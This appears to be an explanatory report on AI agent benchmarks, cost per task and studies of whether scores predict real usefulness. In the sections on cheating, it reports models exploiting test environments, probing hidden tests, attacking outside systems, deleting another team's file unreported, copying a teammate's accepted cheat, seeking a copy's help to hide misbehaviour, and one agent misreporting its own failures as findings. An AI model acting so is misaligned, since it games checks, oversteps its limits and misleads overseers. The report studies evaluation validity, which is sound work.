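A reader commenting on Marcus's essay argues that a 50% success rate can be transformative if a person checks the output. If the output goes directly to a customer, the commenter thinks an agent needs a success rate of 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field.

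Suppose a person needs four hours to do a task and 30 minutes to check an agent's attempt at it. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task themselves. At a 50% success rate, the person spends 2.5 hours on average, saving 1.5 hours. Delegating saves time whenever the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time to do the task, which is 12.5% here. If checking took two hours, an agent with a 50% success rate would save no time. This calculation assumes that the person catches every failure and that failures do no damage.

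Most other metrics don't show reliability either. An average score of 50% could come from an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks or from one that has an even chance on every task. Reporting the share of tasks solved in every run would distinguish them. Over five runs, that share would be 50% for the first agent and 3% for the second. Profit reflects reliability to some extent, because an expensive mistake reduces the balance.

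### Cost and time per task

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 65, and the highest cost. It costs an average of $26.54 per task at its maximum setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. METR paid its contractors about that much for 16 to 32 minutes of work. The model takes 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models.

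Artificial Analysis calculates the cost from the prices of the tokens a model reads and writes. It divides the bill for each benchmark by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the index's weights. The figure leaves out the time people would spend checking the work.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores and costs for the three leading models when it introduced version 5 of the index in October. Ranking them by points per dollar reverses their order:

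| Model at maximum effort | Index score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | 43.3 |

Three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So the cost of a given score can fall quickly even when the highest score hardly changes.

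Token prices alone are a poor guide to these costs. At launch, GPT-6 Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used a third as many tokens on programming tasks, so the cost per task was about the same. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra saved too few tokens to make up for its higher price.

Points per dollar can also make a weak result look good. At its low effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores only 35 but costs just $0.98 per task. That is 36 points per dollar, six times its figure at maximum effort, though it completes much less of the work. A chart of score against cost avoids this problem by showing which models score higher than every cheaper model. In mid-November, most of those models came from OpenAI, and the rest came from Anthropic and Meta.

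### When the expensive model is cheaper

The cost of checking can reverse the ranking again. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks at $10 per attempt, and agent B succeeds on 50% at $2. The cost per success is the cost of an attempt, including any checking, divided by the success rate. Without checking, that is about $17 for A and $4 for B. If checking each attempt costs more than $38, A has the lower cost per success.

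| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Cost per success with free checking | $16.67 | $4.00 |
| Cost per success if checking costs $50 | $100.00 | $104.00 |

Model A costs less overall once checking costs more than $38 per attempt. The cheap model is therefore more attractive for code with a good automatic test than for a legal memo that a lawyer has to read.

Few metrics include cost in the score, but many limit the money, time or tokens an agent can use. FrontierMath Erdős limits spending, Terminal-Bench 4.0 limits time, and the Remote Labor Index limits both. METR limits tokens and time but also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, so cost has little influence on its horizons. Artificial Analysis tests models at several effort settings and publishes the cost next to each score. Arena's voters don't see the price, so they have no reason to prefer a cheaper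 answer of nearly the same quality.

A dollar limit favours models with low prices, and a time limit favours fast ones. Without any limit, a developer can raise its model's score by spending more on each task. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the budget and the effort setting.

### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

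METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest figure is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at the suite's 131-day doubling time. The choice of curve has a much smaller effect on a horizon.

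An agent's score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks, solves six as intended, fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes.

Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures probably understates the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding them overstates ability if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Discarding also removes data where METR has the least, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left several of the most informative long tasks with no results.

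METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Repeating the tasks with clearer rules might have helped, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

### How evaluators find cheating

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert.

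Without that review, a rough calculation suggests the measured horizon could be about 45% too long. If an agent appears to succeed on half the tasks at its horizon and 16% of those successes are illegitimate, its true success rate there is 42%. The 45% estimate follows from that rate and a typical slope of 0.6.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating, which occurred in all of AISI's capability evaluations. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models tested, 7.8%. Some models searched the internet for existing solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code that contacted outside internet services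 and set off a security alert.

AISI checked for cheating by asking the models whether they had cheated and by analysing their written reasoning. Neither method caught every case, so people review the transcripts before AISI publishes a capability result. This takes time and becomes harder as runs get longer.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures cheating itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

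The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over the scenarios. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
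| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An analyst can't use these rates to correct other benchmark scores. Gray Swan counts harmful shortcuts, such as deleting the file, that would not necessarily raise a score elsewhere. The rate also depends on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be much too low for agents that share their work.

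A low rate could also mean that a model hides its cheating better. METR raised this concern about future models after OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Automatic scoring and human judges

Automatically scored benchmarks are the most exposed to direct exploits, because an agent can look for the expected answer or write code that passes the tests without doing the task. METR's time horizon and Terminal-Bench both have this weakness. A composite index also has it to the extent that its component benchmarks do, though cheating on one benchmark changes the total less than it changes that benchmark's own score.

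Some automatic checks are harder to exploit. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, has no answer key for an agent to find. Private tasks stop an agent from finding a published solution, but they don't stop it from attacking the scoring program. Since October, 60% of the Intelligence Index has come from benchmarks with private tasks or answers.

In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, human evaluators look at the finished work, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with a test script. The evaluators can still accept work that only looks complete, and so can the users whose reactions determine Arena's agent scores. AI judges can be even more lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found when it tried one on the Remote Labor Index.

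Profit rewards a different kind of cheating, such as the deception of suppliers on Vending-Bench 2.

The published evidence includes more cases of agents exploiting automatic tests than of flawed work fooling human judges, but the exploits usually leave a record, so a reviewer can find them and rescore the runs. When a human judge overlooks a missing analysis in a polished report, the log may contain nothing suspicious. Human judging therefore protects a score from tampering, but only an expert with enough time to check the substance can protect it from work that looks convincing but is flawed.

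## Which metric best predicts usefulness

An agent can earn a high score without cheating and at low cost, yet still be of little help at work. To test whether a metric predicts usefulness, researchers need to compare it with a separately measured outcome, such as whether a colleague accepts the agent's work, how much time a person saves, or how much more finished work a team delivers.

Employers check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with how well the same people later do the job. An equivalent study of AI would compare many models' scores with what each model achieved for similar users on similar work, but very few studies do this. Most instead find that models with high scores are less useful than the scores suggest. This is a reason not to take the scores literally, but they may still rank models correctly.

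### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher has a benchmark score and a measure of time saved for a dozen models released over three years. Both will have risen, because newer models are better at almost everything. Each number then has a part that reflects this shared improvement and a part of its own. If the separate parts are unrelated and equally large, the correlation is:

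correlation = S² / (S² + N²)

Here S is the standard deviation of the shared part across the models, and N is the standard deviation of each separate part.

| Models compared | S | N | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen models from three years | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Leading models released in the same season | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Any metric that rises over time would correlate with time saved about as well as this one does (0.90). If the shared improvement were perfectly steady, a model's release date would predict time saved even better, with a correlation of 0.95. The metric is almost no help in choosing between this season's leading models, as the second row shows.

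A dozen models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.94, so a study of that size could rarely show that one metric predicts usefulness better than another. The most informative studies compare models that two metrics rank differently, or have the same people use different models.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

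METR's March 2026 merge study is one of the few to compare a metric with human decisions for several models. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without being told who had written each one. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

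On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the share of changes that passed the automatic tests. Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could prevent many of these flaws.

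METR also calculated a time horizon from each kind of verdict:

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The tests and the maintainers also rank the models differently. GPT-5 is second according to the tests but joint last according to the maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of the Claude models. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.46, but with five models the true correlation could be almost anything. METR also warns that the horizons are unstable because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

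The maintainers also judged the same code the tests had scored, so the study measures how much automatic grading differs from human grading. That is an easier question than whether a benchmark predicts success on new work. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

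In an earlier, smaller comparison of automatic and holistic scoring, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. In holistic scoring, a reviewer considers everything a change needs before a project can use it. The human solutions to those 18 tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the merge study. A large change gives a reviewer more to object to, so the 24-point gap may understate the difference on larger tasks.

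### Doing Epoch AI's work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, in which Epoch AI gives models its own staff's tasks and holds them to the same standards as employees. A score of 100% on a task's rubric means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

The 11 tasks in October ranged from designing graphics and building interactive data tools to planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of the six models received about as much context as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

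Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that if a person had submitted any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The 65% score also doesn't mean that models are two-thirds of the way to automating the tasks, since they may have met the easier requirements first. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

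When Hong repeated the exercise in November, even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the employee standard.

That gap doesn't show that the ECI ranks models badly. In October, Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index and Astra scored 169, and they tied on Epoch AI's tasks. On a benchmark with a typical slope of 0.1, a three-point difference corresponds to only about seven percentage points, which could easily go undetected with 11 tasks. The open-weight models did worse than the leading proprietary ones even on well-defined tasks, as their lower index scores would suggest.

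Epoch AI's choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing most of what remains. The reports are a good guide to which jobs Epoch AI should hand over to AI next, but they don't measure how much of its work AI can already do. Fable 5.2 produces acceptable work on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so the share of work AI can do also depends heavily on the job.

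### Work that depends on judgment

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November 2026 update useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR had also used an exercise like the update's philosophical arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. The five tasks in that evaluation included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026).

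These results are more relevant to research than a coding score, but they can't yet be used to check the time horizon. A rating that moves from clearly below a bar to just above it has no unit, so nobody can tell whether judgment improved as fast as time horizons did. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI has reported a related gap. Its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. The employees' tasks were more difficult and also harder to check. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap, because a model can do worse on more difficult tasks even if the original suite ranks models perfectly.

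### Time saved in randomised trials

Trials with developers directly measure time saved. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR compares the time horizon with METR's developer trial. The horizon measures what an agent can do by itself, while the trial measures what happens when people are allowed to use AI in their existing work.

The first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time could already complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a reader of the benchmark would have expected a speed-up.

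METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
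| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

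Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the bias will reduce the saving measured in the trial to 17%.

Time became harder to record because developers using several agents often worked on something else while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial no longer gives a reliable estimate of how much.

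Time horizons, index scores and benchmark percentages all rose between the two trials, so they all predict the direction of the change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. The change therefore can't show which metric best predicts usefulness.

### How much time a higher score saves

METR's November 2026 pilot avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. People worked about 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Fable 5 is 7.5 ECI points ahead, so by the rule of five points per doubling, its time horizon should be about 2.8 times as long. The gain in speed was therefore smaller than the predicted gain in time horizon.

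The same relationship between horizon and time saved may not hold elsewhere. If it did, each doubling of the horizon would cut the time people need by about a third. In a 2025 trial by Merali, people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with different models, and each year of model progress cut task time by about 8% (cited in Hua, 2026, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, so the saving is only about 5% per doubling.

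| Evidence | Change in horizon | Change in time needed | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, optimising a script | 2.8 times (converted from ECI) | −44% | 32% |
| Merali's trial, office tasks | 3.3 times (one year at the original pace) | −8% | 5% |

Both rows use converted horizons instead of measured ones, and the pilot covers only one task. Still, the sixfold difference in the last column is too large to ignore. The time a better model saves probably depends on how much of the work the older model could already do and how much still needs a person.

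Merali's trial comes closer than most to testing how well a metric predicts usefulness, because it compares several models on the same kinds of work. But its trend by year shows only that newer models help more, not which metric best predicts how much they help. Refitting the results against time horizons, index scores and work-sample ratings would be an easy next step, if the same models have all three.

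### Losing a better model for 19 days

Hua found a way to study people's own work without asking them to give up AI. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0%. Access returned on 1 July.

Hua followed 297 developers whose public code changes on GitHub named Fable 5, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days. Hua compared each developer with their own record at other times and subtracted shifts that affected everyone on the same day.

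Fable 5 appeared in 82% of the developers' pull requests before the suspension and in under 1% during it. But access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

Hua also examined ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. In six of them, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. None significantly changed the merge rate, and five of the six estimates were negative. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%.

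Of these studies, this one tests most directly whether a benchmark predicts usefulness, because it compares several differences in score with differences in the same people's work. Its weakness is that it measures that work by the share of pull requests merged. The Fable 5 users were getting 92.7% of theirs merged before the model came out, so the share could not have risen by 10.8 points to match the benchmark. A merge also shows mainly that the author was satisfied, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author had merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

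Hua also looked at outcomes with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour stayed at about three-quarters, and the share that failed automatic checks didn't change either.

Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents work that the older model can already do. Their pull requests didn't become visibly harder after an upgrade. The descriptions didn't get longer or mention more files, and the share of new features stayed the same. If so, the benchmark may measure a real ability that people seldom use.

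Hua's result and METR's pilot are compatible. If a better model makes people 1.8 times as fast on a tenth of their work and no faster on the rest, the same work takes 0.9 + 0.1/1.8 = 0.956 times as long, and output rises by 4.7%. If the faster part were a fifth of the work, output would rise by 9.8%, which is still just inside Hua's interval for weekly output. A model can therefore help a lot on hard tasks without clearly raising a count of everything developers finish.

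### Output across a whole company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a software company that set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience. With strict controls for the calendar month, He and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 times at the level of use they observed. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

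Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study, and the gain was not clearly larger after any of them. That fits Hua's finding but is weaker evidence, because the company's records don't show which model each developer used or when anyone switched. Experience with the tools seems to have mattered more than any one release.

The extra work fell on code reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality. The company is an unusually favourable case, because it had unlimited use of the tools and its management encouraged experiments.

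Counting output has another problem, which METR calls task substitution. People use AI to do different work, so gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value can differ. Suppose an analyst who used to make one chart a week in two hours now makes ten in the same time. Output is ten times as high, but the value of the work has risen by much less, because the other nine charts were not worth making when each took two hours.

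Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a note listed by METR, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents give individual researchers a gain of more than two times, far below the eightfold increase in code. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure, and the first developer trial had already shown that people judge their own speed-up poorly.

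### The record of each metric

Only two of these studies relate a published metric to a separate outcome across several models, and both use percent-correct scores on programming benchmarks. Merali's trial relates an outcome to model progress over time. The others show gaps or compare only two models.

| Metric | Closest test against usefulness | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent-correct score | SWE-Bench Pro against merged work (Hua) | No detectable relationship in six upgrades | Differences across several models |
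| Percent-correct score | SWE-bench Verified against maintainers' decisions (METR) | Scores 24 points too high; GPT-5 falls from second to joint last | Ranking of five models, plus a gap |
| Time horizon | Figures from OpenAI and Google on employees' tasks | Horizons at 80% success dozens of times longer | Gap |
| Composite index | Automation Reports (Hong) | The two leading models miss the employee standard | Gap |
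| Pairwise ratings, work samples, money earned, step counts | None known | | |

The two studies of percent-correct scores don't show that these scores predict usefulness worse than other metrics do. Researchers have tested percent-correct scores more because the code is public and projects record what they merge. A time horizon or composite index calculated from similar programming tasks might have predicted usefulness no better. In Hua's suspension analysis, almost any metric would have led to the same wrong prediction. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 231 points on AA-Briefcase and had nearly twice its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, so those metrics would also have led people to expect a visible difference.

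The pilot's result can't establish which metric is best. Fable 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.6 on general capability, and it helped people more in the pilot. The result would count against a metric only if that metric ranked Opus 4.6 above Fable 5.

METR's assessment of Anthropic used a composite index to measure the outcome, so it doesn't validate composite indices either. Validating one would require a separate measure, such as the time researchers need to reach a fixed result.

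Work samples and the Remote Labor Index use the tasks that most resemble paid work, which is a reason to expect their scores to predict usefulness. But human judgments of that work are part of the score, so they aren't independent evidence that it does. Establishing predictive validity would require showing that models with higher scores also save more time, or get more work accepted, in workplaces that weren't involved in the test.

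Arena's leaderboard for agents comes closest to measuring usefulness directly, because it is based on people's reactions while they work on their own projects. But nobody seems to have checked its scores against what happened to that work later. Profit in a real business is itself an outcome, but it can't show which agent is more useful while they all lose money.

### A test that could separate the metrics

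Such studies would be far more informative if they compared models that the metrics rank differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini has the longer 80% horizon. If people randomly assigned to use Gemini finished their work sooner than those assigned Opus, that would be evidence that the 80% horizon is the better predictor. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the ECI but behind it on AA-Briefcase, so a trial with those two could test whether the index or a pairwise rating better predicts usefulness.

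The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose that individual completion times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, and that one model makes people 20% faster than the other does. A trial would need about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying each person $50 an hour for eight hours would cost about $180,000 for a single pair of models, and the models might be out of date before the trial ended. Having everyone work with both models on similar tasks would reduce the number of people considerably, because each person's times with one model could be compared with their own times with the other.

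Records of ordinary use cost less to collect than trials. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff as a possible substitute for trials, though only to set an upper limit on the gains. Because people choose which model to use, such records can give misleading comparisons between models. When Hua pooled pull requests from July and August, those naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer on the same project, the difference fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.
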